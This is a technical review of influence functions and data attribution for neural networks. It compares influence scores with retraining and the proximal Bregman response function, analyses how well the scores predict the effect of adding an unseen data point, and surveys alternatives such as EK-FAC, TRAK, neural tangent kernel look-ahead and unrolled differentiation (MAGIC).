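In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) removed training points one at a time, retrained the model, and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate. The Spearman correlation was 0.987 for logistic regression but only 0.039 for a multilayer perceptron, a simple network of fully connected layers. The perceptron's estimates did have a correlation of 0.916 with a different reference, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF),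 which describes how a trained network responds to a change in one point's weight if its predictions and parameters have to stay close to where they were.

Each experiment removed only 20 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.48 for the correlation with retraining and from about 0.79 to 0.97 for the correlation with the PBRF. The perceptron's estimates clearly match the PBRF much better than they match retraining, but 20 points are too few to tell whether they match retraining poorly or not at all.

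### Which assumptions fail

Influence functions can still apply when a network's loss has many minima, though critics often treat these minima as the main problem. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that if the Hessian at a minimum is invertible, a small change in one point's weight moves that minimum smoothly, and the usual formula gives the direction and speed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the same point and call it a misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. But the formula describes the movement of one particular minimum, and a network retrained from scratch may end up in another.

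The Hessian causes more practical trouble. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along perpendicular directions, and in a trained network most are close to zero. Some are negative, so the loss curves downwards in those directions and the network is not at a minimum. In a ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation penalty added only about 0.0001 to each eigenvalue.

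Negative curvature can also make the calculation fail. The conjugate gradient solver, which Koh and Liang used, assumes that all the curvatures are positive. When Schioppa and colleagues used it on their networks, the estimates had no predictive power. They switched to the closely related conjugate residual method, which tolerates negative curvature. They warn that researchers could mistake a failure of the solver for a failure of influence functions.

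Schioppa and colleagues examine two more assumptions, both about the path of training. The influence formula uses only the final model. TracIn, an alternative, adds up gradient dot products from several stages of training, but it treats each step's contribution as independent, even though a change at an early step alters the gradients at all later steps. They derive the term that TracIn leaves out, which involves the Hessian at every step. They conclude that only the assumption of a small change can't be repaired, because small differences between two training runs grow.

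### Five gaps between the score and retraining

Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. They start with a network retrained without a point and turn it into the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at each step. The size of each step shows how much that change contributes to the disagreement.

The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the initial weights (a cold start) and from the trained weights (a warm start). If the loss has a single minimum, both starts lead to the same model. If the loss is quadratic but flat in some directions, gradient descent goes to the minimum nearest its starting point, so the two starts can lead to different models.

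The *proximity gap* comes from damping. Damping of strength $\lambda$ has the same effect as adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ to the restart, where $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters. A damped score therefore corresponds to a restart in which the network is penalized for moving away from $\theta^s$.

The *non-convergence gap* arises because practitioners usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum, so a restart continues to improve the fit to all the other data. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier of points in a plane. When they removed one point, the influence estimate moved the decision boundary only near that point, whereas restarting training moved the whole boundary. They regard the extra training as a nuisance because the aim is to measure the effect of the point.

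The *linearisation error* consists of the extrapolation error that also arises in models with a single optimum and the error from treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. The *solver error* comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Koh and Liang found their stochastic solver more accurate than conjugate gradients, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different amounts of damping for the two solvers.

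To measure the parts, they trained each base network, then deleted a random training point and retrained from the same initial weights for 1.5 times as many epochs. They kept the same batch order for as long as the base network had trained. The restarts ran for half as many epochs as the base network. The table shows the average distance between the outputs of successive stages on the training data for four of their models.

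| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnoses | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

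The first three gaps account for most of the disagreement in every network. Bae and colleagues call them "gaps" rather than errors because each is the difference between the answers to two questions. Only linearisation and the solver cause errors in answering a single question, and those errors were small.

The size of each part depends on the training setup. For a perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and a stronger penalty on large weights reduced all five parts. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues reported. More damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but increased the proximity gap, so no single amount of damping minimises all three.

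The warm-start gap is harder to interpret than the others. The retrained network shares its initial weights and early batches with the base network, so the missing point causes their first difference. But small differences can grow over a thousand epochs, and Bae and colleagues did not average over seeds, so part of the gap may be seed noise that would cancel over many runs.

One of their additional experiments supports the claim that extra training hides the effect of a point. They restarted each network twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen point. They then added the difference between the two sets of parameters to the original network and measured the loss. On four datasets, the Spearman correlations with the influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary restarts.

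### The question that the PBRF answers

The PBRF removes the first three gaps by changing the reference. Let $f(\theta,x)$ be the network's output for the input $x$, and let $L(u,y)$ be the loss of an output $u$ when the correct label is $y$. For removing a training point $z$, the PBRF is the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1n\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

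The first term replaces the training loss. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the amount by which the loss at a new output $u$ exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old output $u^s$:

$$D_i(u,u^s)=L(u,y_i)-L(u^s,y_i)-\nabla_uL(u^s,y_i)^\top(u-u^s).$$

For half the squared error, this is $\tfrac12(u-u^s)^2$, and the label cancels out. For the usual classification loss, minimising it amounts to training on the network's own old predictions instead of the labels. In both cases the term is already at its minimum of zero at the current parameters, so further training on the old data can't reduce it, even if the network had not converged. The second term pushes up the loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters near their current values.

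The objective thus describes what a trained network would become if it were made worse at one example while its other predictions and its parameters changed as little as possible. Retraining without the example is different because the retrained network never learned that example.

On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates for four convolutional networks with the results of retraining from scratch and with the PBRF. The Spearman correlations were between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the PBRF.

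Grosse and colleagues write the objective for adding a point, which only changes the sign of the middle term:

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\frac1n\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

Now the network has to learn the candidate while preserving what it already does. The first-order approximation to the resulting change in validation loss is

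$$-\frac1n\,g_V^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z,$$

where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that ignores the network's own curvature and therefore has no negative eigenvalues. This is the add-one-in score with damping and a better-behaved curvature matrix.

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. The estimates correlated better with the PBRF than gradient dot products did. However, the 500 examples in each test came from the training data, so the tests measured the effect of giving more weight to a point the network had already seen. Grosse and colleagues say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

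### How predictions fade with further training

Schioppa and colleagues approach the same disagreement through time. They compare two training runs that share their initial weights and batches, except that one also gives some examples an extra weight $\epsilon$. After $T$ steps, if $S$ is the sum of the step sizes so far, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

$$C\epsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big).$$

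Here $C$ limits how strongly the extra weight changes the gradients, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. The bound is proportional to $\epsilon$ for a fixed training length, but it grows exponentially as training continues. A straight-line approximation fails once the runs are far apart.

Upper bounds often overestimate, so the researchers measured the divergence. They took two partly trained networks, a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training. In both networks, the divergence grew exponentially with $S$, steeply at first and then more slowly.

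In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues tested the influence scores directly. From a fixed checkpoint, they continued training while subtracting one hundredth of a chosen training example's loss at every step. They did this separately for each of 32 training examples and compared the predicted and actual loss changes on 16 test examples. For BERT, the Pearson correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it reached only about 0.3 and faded more slowly. The correlation also faded for T5, another language model, and for a vision transformer, which started with a higher correlation than the ResNet.

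The experiment makes a much larger change than removing one point. A CIFAR-10 image normally has a weight of 1/50,000 in the average training loss, so subtracting a hundredth of its loss at every step is like removing 500 copies of it. The image's total weight becomes negative, so training pushes the network to get it wrong. A smaller change should stay predictable for longer, but if its effect grows exponentially, the prediction would still eventually fail.

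The fading also comes from comparing one run with another. As in the noisy leave-one-out tests of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, two runs can diverge in directions that vary by seed, while the average over seeds still shifts as predicted. The results of Schioppa and colleagues show that a score poorly predicts the outcome of one long training run, but they don't rule out that it predicts the average of many runs.

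If a candidate is added at the start of training, the runs with and without it can diverge throughout training. The score is therefore likely to be unreliable for predicting the result of a single retraining, but more trustworthy for predicting the average over many runs. Adding a candidate during brief fine-tuning is much closer to the conditions in which the score worked.

Even then, the damping should suit the length of the fine-tuning. Suppose the network trains on the enlarged dataset for $t$ steps of size $\eta$. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the candidate's pull by about

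$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta t\sigma}}{\sigma},\qquad\text{while a damped score multiplies it by}\qquad\frac{1}{\sigma+\lambda}.$$

With damping $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$, the influence estimate agrees with $t$ steps of gradient descent of size $\eta$ when the curvature is very high or very low. A run of 100 steps of size 0.01 corresponds to a damping of 1, and a run of 10,000 steps of the same size to a damping of 0.01. Bae and colleagues also note this similarity between damping and early stopping. With very little damping, the estimate predicts larger movements in flat directions than a short run can produce.

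### A point the network has never seen

In all their experiments, Bae, Schioppa and their colleagues change the weight of training examples. An unseen candidate differs from training examples in ways that the usual decomposition can hide. The argument below is based on simple models, and experiments on trained networks would have to confirm it.

The most obvious difference between an unseen example and a training example is the size of the gradient. Suppose a classifier has trained until it gives the correct label of each training example a probability of 0.999. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the output is proportional to one minus that probability, or 0.001. A new example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.6 has an output gradient 400 times as large. If the network later trains on this example until the correct label's probability also reaches 0.999,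 the gradient shrinks by the same factor.

The removal and addition scores use these very different gradients. The removal score tends towards zero as the network fits the point, while the addition score tends to overshoot because the new point's gradient shrinks as the network learns it. The overshoot is a factor of $1+h$ in linear regression, but it can be much larger in a flexible network. Training points also lose some of their curvature as the classifier becomes confident, which makes the inverse Hessian larger. This makes the overshoot for a new point worse, but it can also partly offset the removal score's fall towards zero if the damping is weak.

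A linear model with two parameters shows both failures. It starts from $\theta=(0,0)$ and has one training example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and label 1. Gradient descent on the squared error leads to $\theta=(1,0)$. The second parameter doesn't affect the fit, so the loss is flat along it. Retraining with an added candidate, which has inputs $(1,1)$ and label 3, gives $\theta=(1,2)$ and fits both examples exactly. The table gives the parameter shifts for adding the candidate and then removing it, with a damping of 0.01.

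| Change | First-order estimate | PBRF | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the candidate | (1.98, 200) | (0.02, 1.96) | (0, 2) |
| Remove it again | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |

The model at $(1,2)$ fits both examples, so the candidate has no gradient, and restarting training from there without it doesn't move the parameters. The removal estimate and the PBRF are therefore both zero, and almost all of their disagreement with retraining is a warm-start gap. For the addition, the PBRF is close to retraining but the estimate is about 100 times too large in the flat direction, so nearly all of the estimate's disagreement with retraining is linearisation error.

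The example is extreme, but part of the pattern holds for any linear model flexible enough to fit all its data. Gradient descent ends at the parameters closest to its starting point that fit every example. After a candidate is added, it reaches the same parameters whether it starts from the initial weights or from the current model, so additions have no warm-start gap. Restarting from the current model after a removal leaves the parameters unchanged, because they already fit the remaining examples.

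Adding an unseen point is a harder test of the linear approximation than removing a training point, for which Bae and colleagues measured tiny linearisation errors. If a network has almost no gradient on the removed point, neither the PBRF nor its linear approximation moves far, so the two stay close. The PBRF objective also penalises changes to the network's prediction on every training example, including the one being removed, but it has no such penalty for an unseen point.

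The theory of Mlodozeniec and colleagues points to the same difficulty. They prove that, as training settles into a local minimum, the parameter change predicted by unrolled differentiation approaches the influence formula, apart from a component in the flat directions that the formula can't predict. One condition is that the point's gradient has no component in the flat directions; otherwise the predicted change grows without limit as training continues. A perfectly fitted training point meets this condition because its gradient is zero. The candidate in the two-parameter example doesn't meet it, and a new point in a network isn't guaranteed to.

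How much this matters also depends on the validation set. A huge predicted movement in a flat direction doesn't distort the estimate if the validation loss is flat in that direction too. In their small network for predicting concrete strength, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the gradients of the outputs they measured had only a tiny component in the flat directions. The problem may be slight for that network, and also for a language model trained on most of its text only once, because such a model often fits passages it was trained on only a little better than new ones.

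Gradients can also vanish on validation examples. *Influence functions why what and how*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small MNIST experiment in which, for some test images, every training image in the sample had an estimated influence of about zero. It would explain this if the network classified those test images with near certainty, but the post doesn't investigate the cause.

Researchers could test the argument directly with few changes to an ordinary addition experiment. After computing a candidate's addition score and retraining with the candidate over several seeds, they would also compute its removal score from the retrained networks. If the argument is right, the measured effect should usually be smaller than the addition score and larger than the removal score, with the widest gap for candidates the original network got badly wrong.

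### Failure, or a different question

Researchers disagree about what the poor match with retraining means. One view is that influence functions fail at their stated task. People introduced them to machine learning to predict the effect of changing the training data, and in neural networks the predictions are often no better than guesses. *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, another LessWrong post, takes this view and warns readers to distrust any claim that influence functions in neural networks approximate removing or reweighting a point. Its author drew on conversations with Roger Grosse, a co-author of the PBRF paper, who did not agree with everything in the post.

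The post argues that the scores are still useful for forming hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behaviour, and that retraining experiments should then test those hypotheses. When it first appeared, it reported almost no evidence from such experiments. Researchers mostly checked whether the influential examples looked reasonable or whether the scores could detect wrong labels. In one test, the most suspicious tenth of MNIST images contained about 60% of the mislabelled ones.

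Bae and colleagues argue that influence scores accurately estimate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and that this is enough for many purposes. Someone looking for mislabelled or unusually influential examples doesn't need to know exactly what retraining would do. Developers can also compare a new solver's estimates with the PBRF to tell whether the solver improves them.

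Schioppa and colleagues tested a practical use that fits this reading. When a model misclassified a test example, they relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. The benefit over relabelling random training examples with the same wrong label depended heavily on the model. On BERT, the method corrected far more mistakes, but on the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% and took 6% fewer steps.

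Commenters on the two posts questioned whether the PBRF is an interesting target. One asked why it should matter for interpreting a model, since the natural question is what the model would have been like without an example. The respondent conceded that a local method misses data that caused an abrupt change early in training, but argued that the scores can still show what kind of useful information a model extracts from data of a given type. The respondent cited Grosse and colleagues' finding that in larger models the most influential passages share themes with a query rather than just words.

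Another commenter objected that learning an example and then unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it. This is a strong objection to using the PBRF for removals but a much weaker one for additions, because a network that was never trained on the candidate has nothing to unlearn. The PBRF still differs from retraining in timing, because it describes a network trained on the candidate after everything else, whereas retraining includes the candidate from the start.

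Later replies included some of the evidence requested in the first post. Grosse and colleagues had found that a passage's influence drops to almost nothing when its key phrases appear in the opposite order to those in the query. This suggested that a language model trained on "A is B" would not learn "B is A", and separate experiments confirmed it. The author added the result to the post as a successful prediction. It is loosely a prediction about adding training data, but it concerns a whole type of data and doesn't test whether scores can rank individual candidates.

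Another reply was that some influence estimates had predicted how models behave when retrained on random halves of the data. This weakens the claim that the scores are unrelated to retraining, since those models trained on different data instead of restarting near the old parameters. But like the usual LDS, it tests the effect of removing many training points, not of adding one new point.

The two readings lead to different advice for someone choosing new data. For brief fine-tuning of an existing network, the PBRF is close to the quantity they want to predict, and the main worry is that the score overestimates the effect of candidates on which the network has high loss. A high correlation with the PBRF does not replace a retraining test if they plan to train a new network from scratch, because the candidate can affect the whole course of training.

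## Replacements for the basic score: better curvature, linearised retraining and following the training run

Researchers have tried to improve the basic score in three ways. Some keep the first-order formula but use a better curvature matrix. Others treat the network as a linear model and solve the enlarged training problem exactly, which avoids extrapolating from the effect of a tiny weight. A third group differentiates through the training run, so they don't have to assume that training has reached a minimum. All three approaches can score a candidate the network has never seen, but almost all the tests that compare them with actual retraining remove training data rather than add it.

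In the two-parameter example from the previous section, adding the candidate and retraining moves the parameters by $(0,2)$, while the first-order formula with a damping of 0.01 predicts $(1.98,200)$.

### Better curvature

The Gauss–Newton matrix is far too large to store for a modern network. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks it in two steps. It first sets the curvature between different layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. It then replaces each block with two small matrices. For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the loss gradient $s$ at the layer's output. K-FAC treats $a$ and $s$ as independent, so the block becomes

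$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx \mathbb E[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[ss^\top].$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and the two factors have a million each. The independence assumption can be badly wrong, for example when the examples that activate a layer strongly also have large errors. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. This takes another pass over the training data.

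TRAK, the method for which Park and colleagues introduced the LDS, uses random projection instead. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens the gradients but roughly preserves their dot products. It then inverts a small curvature matrix built from the shortened gradients. TRAK averages the results over several trained models and computes a gradient for every example on each model.

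A new candidate needs no special treatment in any of these methods. The curvature matrix comes from the training set alone, and the candidate adds one gradient per model. If a method uses several models, none of them can have been trained on the candidate.

A more accurate Hessian might not give better scores, because neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained fully connected networks on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits and computed influence scores with five versions of the curvature, each rougher than the one before. They compared the scores with the results of retraining on random halves of the data, so their findings concern removing many training points at once.

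More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or slightly better, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix without cross-layer terms, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows each step's share of the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Approximation step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
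|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping cross-layer terms | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

These figures are shares of the fall, not LDS points. The methods differed little after long training. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix mattered most early in training, because the two matrices differ by a term proportional to the network's remaining errors, which nearly vanishes once the network fits its data. Cross-layer terms mattered more in the deepest network than in the shallowest.

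In Hong and colleagues' measurements, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for about 60% of the approximation error after 10 and 100 epochs, but for no more than half of the loss in influence quality, measured by the LDS, in any setting. They conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of both, but their measurements support this only for the approximation error.

The result may not carry over to additions because of how they inverted the matrices. Instead of damping the matrices, which would have affected the five versions differently, they ignored all directions with a curvature below 0.0001 in magnitude. This probably does little harm to the score of a training example, because the example adds curvature along its own gradient. But a new candidate's gradient may lie mostly in directions the training data leave flat. In the two-parameter example, ignoring the flat direction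 gives a predicted shift of $(2,0)$, whereas retraining changes only the second parameter. The study's measure of approximation error wouldn't reveal this problem, since it also used only training gradients.

Even a perfect Hessian does not remove the extrapolation error. For a candidate that the network gets badly wrong, this error may be much larger than the difference between EK-FAC and K-FAC.

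### Retraining a linearised network

A network is approximately linear in its parameters if they stay close to their trained values $\hat\theta$:

$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\hat\theta,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta,x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Linearising the network turns retraining into a regression whose input features are the network's gradients. The regression depends on these gradients only through their dot products, which form the empirical neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta,x)^\top\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta,x')$. For $n$ training examples and a single output, the kernel is an $n\times n$ matrix, however many parameters the network has.

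*Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) uses this linear model to predict how a network would change if it were retrained with one more labelled example. Active learning means choosing which examples to label next. The method adds one row and one column to the kernel and solves the enlarged squared-error regression. It inverts the original kernel only once, then uses that inverse to compute the enlarged kernel's inverse with a few multiplications.

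Let $X$ be the training inputs and $(x',y')$ the candidate, and define

$$c(x)=\Theta(x,x')-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x').$$

If the network already fits its training data, adding the candidate changes the prediction for any input $x$ by

$$\frac{c(x)}{c(x')}\,\big(y'-f(x')\big).$$

If the model doesn't fit the training data exactly, the formula gains a term for the remaining training errors. The function $c(x)$ measures how much the candidate's gradient overlaps with the gradient at $x$, after subtracting the part the training data already determine. The ratio is 1 at the candidate, so the updated model predicts the candidate's label exactly. $c(x)$ is zero at every training input, so the predictions there don't change.

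In the two-parameter example, the enlarged regression gives the correct shift of $(0,2)$, as expected, because the model is linear.

With a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, the solution for squared error is the damped first-order shift divided by $1+h$, as in linear regression, except that the network's gradients replace the inputs in the leverage $h$. In the example, $h$ is about 101, and dividing $(1.98,200)$ by 102 gives $(0.02,1.96)$, the same shift as the PBRF. Someone who already has a damped inverse Hessian could therefore correct much of the overshoot with one extra inverse-Hessian-vector product per candidate. For a classifier with several outputs, the division becomes a small matrix inversion.

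Exact fitting can also make the predicted changes very large when a candidate nearly duplicates a training example but has a different label, because $c(x')$ is then close to zero. A penalty limits these changes. Mohamadi and colleagues save memory by using the gradient of only one of the network's outputs, but the kernel still has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 training examples. When the pool is larger than the training set, the running time grows with the product of the numbers of training examples, candidates and parameters. Retraining for every candidate multiplies this by the number of epochs.

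Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that an infinitely wide network trained to convergence with squared error makes the same predictions whether it is trained on a series of growing datasets or from scratch on the largest. Adding points therefore creates no warm-start gap, just as in a linear model. This may not hold for networks of ordinary width.

In a test on MNIST, Mohamadi and colleagues started with 100 labelled digits and repeatedly chose 20 more from random sets of 4,000. They assumed that each candidate's label was the network's top prediction, and they chose the candidates predicted to change the network's outputs the most. The kernel method was over 100 times faster than retraining for 15 epochs with each candidate, and networks trained on its choices were more accurate. They attribute the difference in accuracy to the difficulty of retraining to convergence for every candidate.

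Two approximations that need less compute did not beat choosing candidates at random, whereas the kernel of the trained network did. One took a single gradient step on each candidate, and the other used the kernel of an infinitely wide network, which doesn't depend on what the actual network has learned. The single step's failure is consistent with the earlier warning that one step can predict the wrong direction of change, but it may also be because the prediction depends heavily on guessed labels.

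Unlike most of the evidence, this experiment adds unseen points. But it measures the accuracy of networks trained on the chosen batches and doesn't compare predicted with actual loss changes for individual candidates. The selection rule also ignores whether a change is good or bad. One could compute a predicted loss change from the same updated outputs and the candidate's true label, but the experiment doesn't show how well that prediction would correlate with the actual change after retraining.

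The kernel can also account for earlier additions. After a candidate receives its label, adding a row and column to the kernel updates the predictions almost instantly, without retraining the network. On MNIST, choosing digits one at a time in this way gave higher accuracy than choosing them in batches. An updated kernel can predict little further benefit from a near-duplicate of a recent addition, while a sum of separate add-one-in scores counts the same benefit twice.

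A related calculation predicts how including a point changes the distribution of a model's outputs over random training runs. The size of this change is called leave-one-out distinguishability. The researchers model the distribution as a Gaussian process, in which the outputs for all inputs are jointly normal, and update it for a new point with the same kind of kernel algebra. They were mainly interested in privacy, so they checked the predictions with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether an example was in the training set. A successful attack shows that including a point leaves a detectable trace, but not whether the point raises or lowers validation loss.

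### Following the training run

Both approaches so far start from the finished network, whereas unrolled differentiation works through the training steps that produced it. Suppose stochastic gradient descent takes $T$ steps of size $\eta_t$, each on a batch of $B$ examples. The candidate is absent from the run, so we can treat it as present with weight zero. The derivative with respect to that weight predicts the effect of including the candidate.

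The calculation runs backwards. Let $b_t$ be the gradient of the final validation loss with respect to the parameters at step $t$. At the end of training it is the ordinary validation gradient, $b_T=g_V$. Each earlier value follows from

$$b_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,b_{t+1},$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at that step. If the candidate would have joined the batch at the steps in a set $K$, its score is

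$$-\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\;b_{k+1}^\top\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_k).$$

One backward pass covers the whole pool of candidates, but each candidate also needs one gradient for every step at which it would appear. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this by adding all the candidates at a single chosen step. The derivative then gives the effect of adding a tiny amount of each candidate at that step. This takes only one gradient per candidate, but the result can depend on the step chosen and may differ from the effect of an example that appears in every epoch.

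The formula connects the gradient dot product with the influence function. If the candidate enters only at the last step, $b_T$ is the validation gradient and the score is a gradient dot product. If training has settled near a minimum and the candidate takes part in the last $t$ steps with an average weight of $1/n$, the score multiplies the candidate's gradient by about $(1-e^{-\eta t\sigma})/(n\sigma)$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$, just as $t$ steps of fine-tuning did in the previous section. As $t$ grows, this tends to $1/(n\sigma)$, the factor in the influence formula.

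Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this limit more generally for removals, as the previous section described. The step sizes have to shrink over time, but slowly enough for training to reach a minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the derivative grows without bound. In their concrete-strength experiment, unrolled and influence estimates agreed more closely when the steps were small. The theorem implies that following the run adds little for a network trained to convergence and matters more when training stops early, as it usually does for language models.

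An unseen candidate in a flat direction is still a problem, because the factor above becomes $\eta t/n$ there and grows with every step. In the two-parameter example, the unrolled estimate is about $(2,21)$ after 100 steps of size 0.1 and about $(2,201)$ after 1,000 steps, while actual retraining ends close to $(0,2)$ in both cases. An unrolled score accounts for incomplete training, but it is still a first-order extrapolation.

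### Exact and approximate unrolling

A simple backward pass would need to store the network's state at every step. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in their paper on approximate unrolled differentiation, avoids this by dividing the run into a few segments. It treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each segment, so it can use a formula like the one above together with EK-FAC. Scoring a new candidate requires gradients from each segment.

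*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. The method stores a few states and recalculates the others when the backward pass reaches them. For $T$ training steps, this takes about $T+T\log T$ steps and enough memory for about $\log T$ states. In practice, one query takes three to five times as long as training the model, or 15 minutes for a small network on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. However, extra queries add little to their running time, while MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each one.

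This makes MAGIC well suited to add-one-in scores. The average validation loss is a single number, so it counts as one query however many validation examples it covers. Scoring each validation example separately takes one query per example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce that computation by handling many queries together.

Ilyas and Engstrom also change what the scores are meant to predict. They fix the initial weights and the data order, so retraining on the same data always gives the same model. The scores then predict how a change to the data would have affected that particular run, instead of the average over seeds. With no seed noise to average out, a test needs only one retrained model for each change to the data.

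MAGIC was tested by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, its LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. With 1% of the fine-tuning data removed for the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy declined as the removed subsets grew towards 20% of the data, as expected of a first-order estimate.

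Part of MAGIC's advantage comes from testing against a single training run. EK-FAC and TRAK are usually meant to predict the average over seeds, so this test penalises them for variation they aren't designed to predict. MAGIC's lead is still large enough to suggest that earlier methods lose a lot of information about how a network was trained.

The abstract of *MAGIC* also mentions adding data, but the paper's experiments cover only random removals. The accuracy should carry over to additions if one example barely changes the run, as in a few epochs of fine-tuning. Over hundreds of epochs, the derivative could overshoot, as it does in the two-parameter example.

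MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in how much each training point is weighted. Many standard training procedures don't respond smoothly, and finding a variant that does can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The scores then leave out any effect the data had during those steps, so they only cover adding a candidate point afterwards.

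### How far back the derivative can reach

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters as the models learned arithmetic. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order the researchers had kept out of the training data.

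Differentiating through a full run of 30,518 steps failed. The backward gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and almost 45% of the scores were too large to represent or otherwise invalid. Limiting the size of the gradient produced usable scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each test used 12 subsets, too few to distinguish either value from zero.

The method worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took the larger model at four stages, trained it for 100 more steps on 25,600 blocks of text, and removed 1% of the blocks at a time. Across 48 removals, the median LDS for the eight test queries was 0.99 at three of the stages and 0.86 at the stage where the model first began to solve the problems. On the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for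 400. Batch size also had a large effect, so no single limit on the number of steps applies in every case.

They also computed the gradient dot product at the start of several of these stretches and checked it against the same retrained models. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 on four stretches of the smaller model, and 0.13 and 0.21 on two stretches of the larger one. The unrolled scores had LDS values from 0.57 to 0.99. Retraining did not support the dot product's ranking, even though the ranking looked plausible, with arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful.

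These removals resemble additions more than most removals do. In the four main tests, the larger model had not trained on any of the blocks before the stretch began and trained on each only twice during it, so each test compared brief training on new data with and without some of the blocks. A direct test of additions would differentiate a stretch that leaves a block out, then rerun it with the block included. The derivative would come from a slightly different run, but two passes over one block among 25,600 should make little difference.

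The effects also shrank in absolute terms as the model improved. From the first stage to the last, the standard deviation of the loss changes fell 44-fold, from about $2.7\times10^{-4}$ to $6.1\times10^{-6}$. But the test loss fell about 600-fold, so the effects grew as a share of the remaining loss, from 0.08% to about 1.1%.

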